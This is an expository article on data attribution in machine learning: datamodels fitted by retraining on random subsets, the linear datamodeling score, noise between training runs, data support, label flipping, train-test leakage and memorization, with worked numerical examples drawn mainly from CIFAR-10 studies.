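# Data attribution and datamodels: predicting a model's behaviour from its training data, and the parallel with component attribution

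## Predicting a model from its training data: the basic setup

Data attribution is the study of how a trained model's outputs depend on the examples in its training data. One of its tools is the datamodel, a simple function that predicts what a model would output if it had been trained on a different selection of the same examples. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name and the framework. A datamodel takes as input a list of which examples were in the training set, not the pictures or text themselves, and returns a number.

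A team whose image classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf may want to find the training pictures responsible. A company that has to delete a customer's records may want to know how its model would behave without them. Both are asking a counterfactual question about what the model would have output if its training data had been different.

### From a dataset to a number

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes machine learning as three steps: choosing the training data, running a learning algorithm on it to produce a trained model, and measuring the model to get a number. The learning algorithm includes everything about the training procedure except the data, such as the architecture, optimizer, schedule and random seed. The measurement is made on one fixed input, called the target example, and the resulting number is called the model output. Together, the three steps define a function,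 f, that maps a choice of training data to the model output. For linear regression, f has an exact formula. For a neural network, the only sure way to evaluate f on a choice of data is to train the network on it. A datamodel estimates the result without that training.

An inclusion vector records which of the n available examples are in the training set. It has one entry per example, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it isn't. With five photographs, the vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) means that the training set contains the first, third and fourth. Ilyas and Engstrom also allow values in between, so an example with weight 0.5 counts half as much in the training loss.

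Researchers can choose which output to measure. One option is the loss on the target example. For classifiers, the simplest choice would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but Ilyas, Park and their co-authors rejected it, partly because it ignores how confident the model was and partly because their fitting method, least squares, is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes. They used the margin instead, which is the score (logit) of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. If a classifier gives a photo of a husky 5.1 for "husky", 3.8 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "cat", the margin is 1.3. A positive margin means the model is right, and a small positive margin means the correct class scored only slightly higher than the best wrong one.

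Each datamodel belongs to one target example. A thousand test photos need a thousand datamodels.

### Why brute force fails

In principle, you could train a model on every possible subset of the data, then look up the answer to any question. Each example is either in or out, so n examples have 2^n subsets. Ten examples would take 1,024 training runs, which you could finish in an afternoon with a small network. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so its number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Ilyas and colleagues cut the time to train a network on half of CIFAR-10 to 17 seconds, but training on every subset would still be infeasible.

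Removing one example at a time reduces the number of retrainings from 2^n to n, though Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that even n is prohibitive for a large dataset. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the model's output when the model is retrained without it. If the husky's margin is 1.3 with the full training set and 1.1 after retraining without one picture, the leave-one-out effect of that picture is −0.2.

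It also leaves open what happens when two examples are removed together. Most methods assume additivity. They give each training example an attribution score, its contribution to the model's output, and predict the output for any subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. A picture whose removal lowers the margin by 0.2 would have a score of about +0.2. If a second picture scores +0.3, these methods predict that training without both lowers the margin by 0.5. (A linear datamodel has this form, plus a constant.) Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. They assume that removing a set of examples has roughly the same effect as the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. This could fail for near-duplicate pictures, where removing both may have a large effect even if removing either one alone has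 none.

### The same data, a different model

Training twice on identical data usually produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The husky's margin might be 1.3 in one run and 0.9 in the next, and swings of that size make a leave-one-out effect of −0.2 hard to see.

Ilyas and Engstrom make this precise by splitting a predictor's expected squared error into two terms. The first is the squared gap between the prediction and the average output over many training runs, which a better predictor can shrink. The second is the variance of the output across training runs, which comes from the training procedure and can't be reduced by any function of the data.

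The usual remedy is to average over training runs, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats the leave-one-out effect as an expectation over them. Averaging can require many runs. In *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effects of 50 single removals on a small GPT-2 model took 2,550 training runs: for each of 50 random seeds, one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example missing. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, which reduced the noise in the comparison. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that on large datasets, even with averaging, a model trained without one example is often indistinguishable from the original.

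The other option, called single-model attribution, is to fix the seed and the data order and ask about one specific model. This makes the variance term zero.

### The linear datamodeling score

People often judge attribution scores by checking whether the top-ranked training examples look relevant. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call this a useful sanity check but a subjective and unreliable one, since two images can look alike without one having much influence on how a model treats the other. They proposed testing how well the scores predict the outputs of models trained on different data. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses large random groups of training examples, whose combined effect is much easier to distinguish from noise than that of a single example.

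For a given target example, computing it takes four steps:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all the same size. The share of the training set in each one is the subsampling fraction.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the target example.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by these sums, rank them again by the recorded outputs, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

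The LDS of a method is the average over many target examples.

In an invented example, the training set has four photos, A, B, C and D, and an attribution method has given them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for the husky. The subsampling fraction is one half, so each subset holds two photos.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Margin after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
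| A, B | 3.0 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| A, D | 1.0 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.5 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the middle two. With no ties, the Spearman correlation for m subsets is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared rank differences. Here D is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and m is 4, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Multiplying all four scores by 100 raises the predicted margin for A and B to 300, when the true margin is 2.4, but the LDS is still 0.8 because the order hasn't changed. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the LDS either, since the subsets are all the same size and every sum rises equally. So a high LDS is evidence that one subset would yield a higher margin than another, but not of what either margin would be. The problem also occurs in practice. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted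 predicted losses against true ones, the predictions of two established methods had the wrong order of magnitude, and they had to rescale them to fit them on the same axes.

The relative sizes of the scores do matter, though. If the method had mistakenly given photo C a score of 50 and left the other scores unchanged, both subsets containing C would move to the top of the predicted ranking, and the LDS would drop from 0.8 to −0.6. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that one badly calibrated outlier can distort the sums for every subset that includes it.

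Noise between training runs also lowers the score, because even a perfect predictor of the average output will misrank some individual runs. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) therefore retrains on each subset several times with different seeds and averages the results before comparing ranks. *RL-IF* (2026), which applies data attribution to reinforcement learning on simulated robots, uses the LDS because the effects of single examples are so small in that setting, and it still needs 32 runs for each of 100 removed subsets.

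The LDS therefore takes far less compute than 2^n retrainings, but more than almost anything else. Park and colleagues put the requirement at 100 to 500 trained models. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) gives a figure of hundreds or even thousands for measures of this kind, which is too many for routine tuning. The LDS is still a standard measure, and methods' scores on it differ widely. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models, and the average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.98.

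### Influencing an output and supporting it

"Attribution" can mean finding a source that confirms a model's output or finding the training data that led the model to produce it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution, which is the kind datamodels address. Suppose a language model says the diameter of the moon is "3,475 kilometers". Any document that confirms the figure corroborates the answer, even if the model never trained on it, and would corroborate the same answer from any other model equally well. A contributing source has to come from the training data, and the 
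test is whether the output changes when the source is removed and the model is retrained.

(There is a third use of the word. Cherian, in *Data Attribution*, a set of lecture slides, lists game-theoretic attribution, which divides the credit for a model's performance among its training examples according to rules of fairness. An example that never changes the performance, for instance, gets no credit.)

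Removing the training texts that state a fact can hurt a model's accuracy on that fact less than removing texts chosen by an attribution method. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short texts labeled with the facts they express. They then took questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly, removed different groups of texts, and fine-tuned again. Removing every text labeled as stating the relevant facts cut accuracy on those questions by 12%, and removing the closest matches from BM25, a keyword search method, cut it by 10%. Removing the texts that scored highest under TRAK, their own attribution method, cut it by 34%, even though TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding the texts that state the facts.

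A model can still produce a fact after all the texts that state it are removed from its training data. Park and colleagues suggest that it may combine other facts, for example inferring which country has the largest pyramid from "the largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt". Or it may pick up a pattern of words, and learn from a sentence about Bulgarians what to call a person from Korea. Mistakes in the labels may explain some of the gap, though the researchers doubt that they explain all of it. The experiment used a small model, and Deng and colleagues point to later work in which the mismatch shrinks as language models improve. Still, the difference between 34% and 12% is large enough that a search for supporting text can't replace a measurement of influence.

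### Origins

Statisticians were measuring the influence of individual data points long before deep learning. In 1974, Frank Hampel described the "influence curve", a tool from robust statistics that shows how far an estimate moves when one data point gets slightly more weight. Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work gave a classic formula for that effect in models fitted by minimizing a loss. In 2017, Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks, using derivatives to approximate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Deng and colleagues date the modern field from that paper. They also list the problems that followed, which arose because the mathematics assumes a convex loss and a fully converged model, and deep networks usually meet neither condition. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues returned to retraining with datamodels. They treated the whole training process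 as a black box, trained a very large number of networks on random subsets of the data, and fitted a simple function to the results. They released the predictions of four million trained networks along with the paper.

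## Fitting a linear datamodel by retraining on random subsets

Ilyas and colleagues' 2022 method predicts a neural network's output with an ordinary regression. Each row of data is one trained network. The inputs are the entries of that network's inclusion vector, and the value to predict is its margin on the target example.

For one target example, the procedure is:

1. Choose a subsampling fraction, say 50%, and draw many random subsets of the training set, all of exactly that size.
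2. Train a new network from scratch on each subset.
3. Run each network on the target example and record the margin.
4. Set some of the networks aside for tuning and testing.
5. Using the rest, fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the inclusion vector.

The linear function is

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

where zᵢ is the inclusion vector's entry for training example i, θᵢ is that example's coefficient, and θ₀ is a constant, the intercept. The regression finds the coefficients that minimize

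(average squared error over the networks) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|).

The second term is an L1 penalty, which makes this regression a LASSO. It penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so examples that don't help the prediction end up with a coefficient of exactly zero. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. Ilyas and his co-authors chose λ separately for each target example by trying 100 values and keeping the one whose datamodel best predicted the margins of 50,000 networks left out of the fit. They then refitted with that value on all the networks.

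### Why these choices

A linear datamodel is attractive because it's small, though a linear function looks like an odd choice of summary when training a deep network takes hundreds of gradient steps on a non-convex loss. For CIFAR-10, a linear datamodel has 50,000 coefficients plus the intercept. Including a coefficient for every pair of images would add more than 1.2 billion.

A linear datamodel assumes that the effects of training examples add up. Ilyas and colleagues admitted that they had very little justification for expecting this to work on deep networks, and they left open why it does. The assumption can also make predictions less accurate. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fitted both a linear datamodel and one that allows interactions to models fine-tuned on factual associations. On subsets left out of the fit, the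 linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the outcome, and the one with interactions explained 67%.

The margin is a better target than correctness partly because correctness discards information about confidence. Correctness also gives a datamodel no variation to fit for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, because on each of these the networks in the pool were either all right or all wrong.

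Least squares also works best when the noise in the output follows a normal distribution. To compare candidate outputs, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested whether the 200 outputs for each test image looked normal. Almost every image failed the test when the output was correctness, the probability of the correct class or the cross-entropy loss. With the margin, the results were consistent with normally distributed outputs. The researchers describe normality as a heuristic, neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) later built datamodels that predict the loss instead, for *DSDM*, a method for selecting language-model training data.

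The L1 penalty reflects a guess that the output on any one image depends on only a few of the training images. If the guess is right, far fewer networks are needed. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method that also trains networks on random subsets and fits a LASSO. They proved that if only k of N training examples matter, the number of networks required grows in proportion to k log N. Going from 50,000 examples to 5 million, with k unchanged, therefore raises the requirement by less than half.

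The choice of subsampling fraction also matters. Suppose the target is a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset contains 90% of the training data, every network is trained on many similar planes and the margin hardly changes, so the regression may give each of those planes almost no weight, even if together they matter a great deal. Lin and colleagues found an extreme case of this when they poisoned some CIFAR-10 training images so that the network would give a test image the wrong label. The network's score for that label didn't change until they had removed more than half of the training data at random.

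Small subsets reveal the effect of such large groups because they sometimes leave out most of the group. But they work badly for an unusual image that depends on three or four training examples. At 10%, those few are nearly always absent, and the regression tends to spread their effect over many other images. Ilyas and colleagues checked this intuition in a simulation that used a linear regression on 125 data points in place of a network, with groups made up of points that shared a feature. Small fractions better predicted the effect of removing large groups, while large fractions were better for small groups.

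Training on smaller subsets also produces less accurate classifiers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0% with all the training data, 89.6% with half and 71.6% with a tenth, so a datamodel fitted at 10% describes noticeably less accurate networks. There may be no single best fraction, and the researchers fitted datamodels at four different fractions.

### One pool of networks for every target

Each target example needs its own datamodel, but the same networks can be used to fit all of them, because running a trained network on another image takes almost no compute. Ilyas and colleagues therefore trained one large pool of networks for each subsampling fraction and ran every network on every image in the training and test sets. They could then discard the networks, because the regressions use only a table of which examples each network was trained on and a table of its margins.

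They used the same pool of networks to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The drawback of sharing is that the datamodels' errors are no longer independent. If a network happens to do unusually well on one picture of a dog, it will probably do well on other pictures of dogs too, and this chance variation affects the datamodels for all of those pictures.

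When the target is a training image, the regression leaves out every network whose subset contains that image. Training on an image pushes a network directly toward the correct label for it, so the network's margin on that image is a poor guide to the influence of the other examples. If each subset contains 50% of the training set, this discards half of the networks.

### A case with three examples

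Suppose the training set has three photos, A, B and C, and every subset holds two of them. The margins on the target are 3 after training on A and B, 2 after A and C, and 1 after B and C. With the intercept fixed at zero and no penalty, the coefficients have to satisfy

θ_A + θ_B = 3, θ_A + θ_C = 2, θ_B + θ_C = 1.

Adding the three equations gives 2(θ_A + θ_B + θ_C) = 6, so the coefficients sum to 3. Subtracting each equation from that total gives θ_C = 0, θ_B = 1 and θ_A = 2. Photo A looks most helpful, and photo C looks irrelevant.

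But nothing in the data requires the intercept to be zero. Here are three fits that all reproduce the three margins exactly:

| Intercept | A | B | C | Prediction for A alone | Prediction for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

If every subset has k examples, you can add any number c to all the coefficients and subtract kc from the intercept without changing the prediction for any subset of that size. The prediction for a subset of size s, however, changes by c(s − k). The fits in the table therefore give the same prediction for every pair but different predictions for subsets of any other size. They also differ on whether C helps. Removing C from the full set of three leaves the predicted margin unchanged if the intercept is 0, lowers it by 1 if the intercept is −2, and raises it by 1 if the intercept is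 2.

Subsets of one size do determine the differences between coefficients. In all three fits, swapping C for A raises the margin by 2.

Ilyas and colleagues draw subsets of one size and include an intercept, so they face the same ambiguity, and in their case the penalty resolves it. If the penalty applies to the coefficients but not to the intercept, then among fits that predict equally well the regression prefers the one whose coefficients have the smallest total size. The totals here are 3, 6 and 2, so a very weak penalty would favor the last row. In general it shifts the coefficients until the middle one is zero. That's a sensible default for 50,000 images if most of them are irrelevant to the target, but it is an assumption and not something the data have shown. (In the example, it makes B the irrelevant photo, for no particularly good reason.)

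If every CIFAR-10 coefficient were too high by 0.0001 and the intercept were too low by 2.5, predictions for subsets of 25,000 images could still be perfect, but the predicted margin for the full training set would be too high by 2.5. This matters for predicting the effect of removing chosen images from the full set, which the researchers also tested. Drawing subsets of different sizes would make it possible to estimate the intercept from the data. Lin and colleagues do vary the size, but they do so because they don't know in advance at what subset size the examples start to matter.

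### What it cost

The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-9s, a small convolutional architecture. Training one on 50% of the training set took 17 seconds on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. A machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 networks a day, so the pool of 300,000 would have taken a little over a week.

The other fractions needed larger pools:

| Subsampling fraction | Networks trained | Networks that saw a given image | Networks that didn't |
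|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 150,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 20% | 750,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 |

The last two columns are averages that follow from the pool sizes. Estimating an image's effect requires networks trained with it and networks trained without it, and whichever kind is rarer limits the precision. Every pool has about 150,000 of the rarer kind, but half-size subsets reach that number with the fewest networks.

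Fitting the regressions was also difficult. With 50% subsets, the inputs alone came to about 60 gigabytes, and standard LASSO software either ran out of memory or didn't finish in a reasonable time. The researchers wrote a solver for graphics processors that fits the datamodels for the whole test set in one pass. They also trained 825,000 larger networks to repeat the process on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite photos labeled by land use.

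Park and colleagues, including several of the same people, later called this estimator an "oracle" of sorts. It predicts well, but it may need tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models, which is often infeasible for models much bigger than a ResNet-9.

### How accurate the predictions are

To test the CIFAR-10 datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random subsets of the same size, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their margins. The correlation between predicted and averaged margins was above 0.99.

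This striking correlation is easy to overinterpret. It compares predictions with averages over 100 networks, not with the output of any one network. It also pools all the test images, and some are easier than others. Suppose networks give a clear photo of a truck a margin of about 8 and a blurry husky a margin of about 1, whatever subset they train on. A predictor that always predicts 8 for the truck and 1 for the husky would have a pooled correlation close to 1, even though it has learned nothing about the training data. The researchers also plotted three randomly chosen images separately, and the predictions tracked the averages within each. But the pooled correlation doesn't measure how closely they do so for a typical image.

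### The noise floor

Single networks are much harder to predict than averages, partly because no function of the training data can predict the variation between training runs. Ilyas and colleagues computed this unavoidable error for CIFAR-10 as the error of an ideal predictor that always returns the true average margin for the subset, and plotted it as a lower bound on their datamodels' error. As long as the seed varies, fitting the datamodel to more networks or making it more flexible can bring its error closer to this bound but not below it.

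The floor is high. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained the same architecture on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half. Using a slightly different definition of the margin, they compared how much it varied with the choice of subset and with the choice of seed. For the median test image, the variance from the seed was 3.43 times the variance from the subset, so most of the difference in margin between networks was not due to the data.

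They also give a formula for what this does to a correlation. If q is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, and each measured output is an average over R networks, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + q/R)

where the true correlation is the one with noise-free averages. For a perfect predictor the true correlation is 1. With q = 3.43, it would have a measured correlation of only about 0.48 with single networks, and about 0.98 with averages over 100.

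A perfect predictor reaches 0.98 on a typical image, so a figure above 0.99 must owe something to the pooling of easy and hard images. Ilyas and colleagues report that datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks had an average rank correlation of 0.32, computed image by image, with the outputs of networks not used in the fitting. The ceiling is around 0.48, and dividing 0.32 by it suggests a correlation of roughly 0.67 with the noise-free averages. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies and two kinds of correlation, but it's probably a fairer picture than 0.99 of how well a datamodel of that size captures the effect of training data on a single image. Datamodels fitted to the full pool, which was three times as large, should do somewhat better.

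The noise is sometimes lower. Vary and colleagues found ratios of 0.19 for BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At those ratios, a perfect predictor's correlation with single runs would be about 0.92 for BERT and 0.85 for GPT-2. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights every time, which probably explains much of the difference.

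### What the penalty is worth

A regression fitted without a penalty to 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than one fitted with a well-chosen penalty to 10,000 networks, despite using thirty times the training compute.

The cause is overfitting. Without the penalty, the regression uses all 50,000 coefficients to match the margins it was fitted to, including the variation that comes from random seeds. Ilyas and colleagues found that it predicted well on the subsets used for fitting and poorly on new ones.

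By a textbook approximation, when least squares estimates p coefficients from m observations, errors in the coefficients add about p/(m − p) times the noise variance to the squared error of its predictions. With 50,000 coefficients and 300,000 networks, that's a fifth of the noise variance. By the measurements of Vary and colleagues, the variation due to the data is only about 0.29 times the noise variance, so the added error would be about two-thirds as large as the variation the datamodel is meant to explain. The penalty avoids most of this error by setting most of the coefficients to zero.

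An even simpler method skips the regression. For each training example, take the average output of the networks that trained on it and subtract the average output of those that didn't. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used this difference of means in 2020 to study memorization. Ilyas and colleagues proved that with half-size subsets and enough networks, it gives the same coefficients as least squares without a penalty, up to a rescaling. They then changed one thing at a time to see where the accuracy of their own method comes from:

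| Method | Networks | Output used | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| LASSO | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The AUC measures how well the predictions separate networks that classify the target correctly from networks that get it wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Switching from correctness to the margin raised the AUC from 0.555 to 0.653, even though a test of predicting correctness should favor methods that use correctness. Adding the penalty raised it to 0.724. Both gains were larger than the 0.026 gained earlier by quadrupling the number of networks.

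## What datamodels show about how predictions depend on data

Ilyas and colleagues fitted their datamodels to random subsets of the training data, but most practical questions are about deliberately chosen subsets. To find out why a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, for example, you would remove the pictures that seem responsible. That could remove every picture of a common kind, whereas a random half of the data would still contain about half of them. Datamodels that are accurate for random subsets therefore won't necessarily be accurate for targeted removals.

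### Removing chosen images

To test targeted removals, Ilyas and colleagues took 300 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from the satellite dataset. For each target they picked 30 sets of training images to remove, using five ways of ranking the training images and six set sizes from 10 to 1,280. Two rankings came from the datamodel: largest coefficients first, and most negative first. The other three came from influence functions, from similarity in a trained network's internal representation, and from TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of a training example and the target at several points during training. (On CIFAR-10, they used these three for only 100 of the targets.)

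A datamodel predicts the effect of removing a set of training examples by summing their coefficients. To measure the true effect, the researchers retrained without the set, usually 20 times, and compared the average margin with that of networks trained on all the data.

The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. The satellite classifier was only 34% accurate, even when trained on all its data.

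These correlations also pool many targets, but they compare changes in the margin, so mixing easy and hard images doesn't inflate them as it did the figure of over 0.99. The removed sets vary greatly in size, though, so some of the correlation must come from telling large effects from small ones.

The ambiguity in the intercept is less of a problem here, because if every coefficient were too high by 0.0001, the predicted effect of removing 1,280 images would be off by only 0.128. Removing up to 2,560 images whose coefficients were zero also hardly changed the margin, which supports the assumption behind the L1 penalty that most images are irrelevant to any one target. But 2,560 images are only 5% of the training set, and many tiny effects could still add up over a larger group.

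Predictions became less precise when the researchers removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the data, but the correlation stayed high. The correlation was somewhat weaker but still held when they retrained with a ResNet-18 instead of the ResNet-9 that the datamodels describe.

### How few images a prediction depends on

The data support of a target example is the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes the model misclassify it on average. Ilyas and colleagues count a target as misclassified when its average margin is below zero.

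Suppose the husky's margin is 2.0 and its three largest coefficients are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Removing the first image should lower the margin to 1.1, removing the second as well should lower it to 0.4, and removing all three should lower it to −0.1, which would flip the prediction. The predicted data support is therefore three images. This estimate takes no retraining, but a small error in a coefficient can change it. If the third coefficient were really 0.3, removing all three images would leave the margin at 0.1 and the prediction wouldn't flip.

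The researchers therefore used the coefficients only to decide which images to remove, and retrained to see what happened:

1. Remove the 10 training images with the largest coefficients, train 20 networks on the rest, and average the target's margin.
2. Do the same with 20 images, then 40, and so on up to 1,280.
3. Interpolate between these results to estimate how many removals bring the average margin to zero.
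4. Add 20% to that number.

The extra 20% corrects for the interpolated number, which was often slightly too low. Removing exactly that many images and retraining flipped only 67% of the targets, while removing the extra 20% as well flipped 92%. The result is still an upper bound on the data support, since a smaller set might also flip the target.

About half of the 300 test images had an estimated data support of 250 images or fewer. For over a quarter it was below 100, and for a fifth it was below 40, which is less than 0.1% of the training set.

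The paper's overview gives a different figure for half of the images: fewer than 200, or 0.4% of the training set. The results section has 250 and also calls it 0.4%, although 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. The extra 20% probably explains the difference, since an estimate of about 208 becomes 250 once it's added. If so, 250 is the better figure, because removing the smaller number often failed to flip the prediction. (In the conference version, Ilyas and colleagues give the share as 4%, which would be 2,000 images and must be a slip.)

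The other rankings were much worse at finding small sets. Even with the best of them, flipping a fifth of the targets required removing more than 600 images per target, compared with 40 for the datamodels. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), tests of this kind are now standard for comparing attribution methods. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents algorithms that use influence functions to search for such sets.

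Data support describes the average of many training runs. Margins vary so much from run to run that even if the husky's average margin is −0.1, many individual networks will still classify it correctly. A small data support is evidence that classifying an image correctly usually depends on those training images, but a given network might classify it correctly without them.

Most of this evidence also comes from small image classifiers. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, ran a similar test on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For 16 of 30 test images, they could flip the prediction by removing fewer than 130 training images. This suggests brittleness isn't unique to CIFAR-10, though the sample was small and the network was a ResNet-18 with 67% accuracy.

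It's less clear what happens in much larger models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changing the training data distribution usually affects small and large models in similar ways, even when the small model is 175 times smaller. A model 370 times smaller tended to be a poor guide to the large one. These experiments changed the data distribution, so they don't show that a large model's predictions depend on the same few examples as a small one's.

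### Changing labels instead of removing images

Mislabeling training images affects predictions more than removing them does. For each of the same 300 targets, Ilyas and colleagues found the wrong class to which networks gave the highest average score. They then relabeled the training images with the largest coefficients as that class and retrained. For half of the targets, mislabeling 35 images was enough to flip the prediction.

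Removing a picture of a husky from the training data takes away evidence for the label "husky", while relabeling it "wolf" also adds evidence for "wolf". A prediction can therefore be easy to flip with wrong labels even if it has a large data support. For simpler models, namely binary classifiers with a convex loss, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training points could always flip a prediction.

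You may not need a datamodel to find the images to mislabel. Singla and colleagues trained a single network without labels and used it to rank training images of the target's class by how similar they were to the target. They then compared this ranking with datamodels on 100 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Method | Flipped by mislabeling fewer than 30 images | Flipped by removing up to 1,280 images |
|---|---|---|
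| Similarity, one network | 47% | 55% |
| Datamodels, 10,000 networks | not given | 31% |
| Datamodels, 300,000 networks | 50% | more than 55% |

With mislabeling, ranking by similarity did almost as well as datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks. With removal, it beat datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks but not those fitted to 300,000. The removal results are therefore better evidence that the coefficients contain more than visual resemblance. They also suggest that Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels against a weak similarity ranking. That ranking used a network trained with labels, and Singla and colleagues found that most networks trained without labels gave better rankings.

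### Look-alikes and leaked test images

The training images with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, usually resemble the target. Those with positive coefficients tend to come from the target's class, and those with negative coefficients from other classes. For example, training on an image of a wolf that looks like the husky would probably lower the husky's margin.

The subsampling fraction affects which similar training images get the largest coefficients. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets gave several near-duplicates of the target some of its largest coefficients, while the one fitted on 50% subsets did not. For other images, the reverse was true.

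Ilyas and colleagues used this resemblance to look for train-test leakage, where a test image or a near-copy of it also appears in the training set. A classifier can get such an image right by remembering it, so leakage inflates test accuracy. For every CIFAR-10 test image, they showed paid annotators the training images that the datamodel ranked highest and asked which ones showed the same object. Nine people judged each test image, and for roughly 10% of the test set, more than half of them agreed on a match.

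Other estimates are lower. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and cites another group's estimate of 8%. Part of the gap arises because Ilyas and colleagues told annotators to count the same car photographed from two angles, which isn't a near-duplicate in the usual sense. The datamodels may also have found pairs that other searches missed, but we can't tell from these percentages.

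The satellite images allow a more objective check, because each one comes with geographic coordinates. Even with duplicates already removed, about 20% of the test images were within a quarter of a mile of a training image. Ilyas and colleagues counted how often that training image was among the ten with the largest coefficients in the test image's datamodel. Datamodels consistently found these nearby images more often than a search for the most similar images in a network's internal representation.

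### Memorized examples

Two years before datamodels, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used random subsets of the training data to study why networks memorize odd or mislabeled images, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define the memorization score of a training example as the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. If networks correctly classify an unusual photo of a bee 90% of the time when it's in the training set and 20% when it isn't, its score is 0.7.

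Feldman proposed that memorization is useful because many images belong to rare kinds with only one or two examples in the training set. A learning algorithm can't distinguish a rare kind of bee from a labeling mistake when it has only one example, so it has to memorize both to do well on rare bees.

To test this, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. They used a random 70% of the training data for each network. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images had the larger effect even though some were mislabeled or unrecognizable.

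The researchers then looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised the chance of a correct answer on the second by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended this strongly on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the full test set fell by 2.54 points, and those 888 images accounted for almost all of the drop.

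This fits the theory well, but some of it comes from leakage between the training and test sets rather than from rare kinds of image. When the effect was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or part of the same series of photos, and *Do We Train on Test Data?* reports near-duplicates for 10% of the CIFAR-100 test set. Still, more than 80% of the effects were smaller than 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series.

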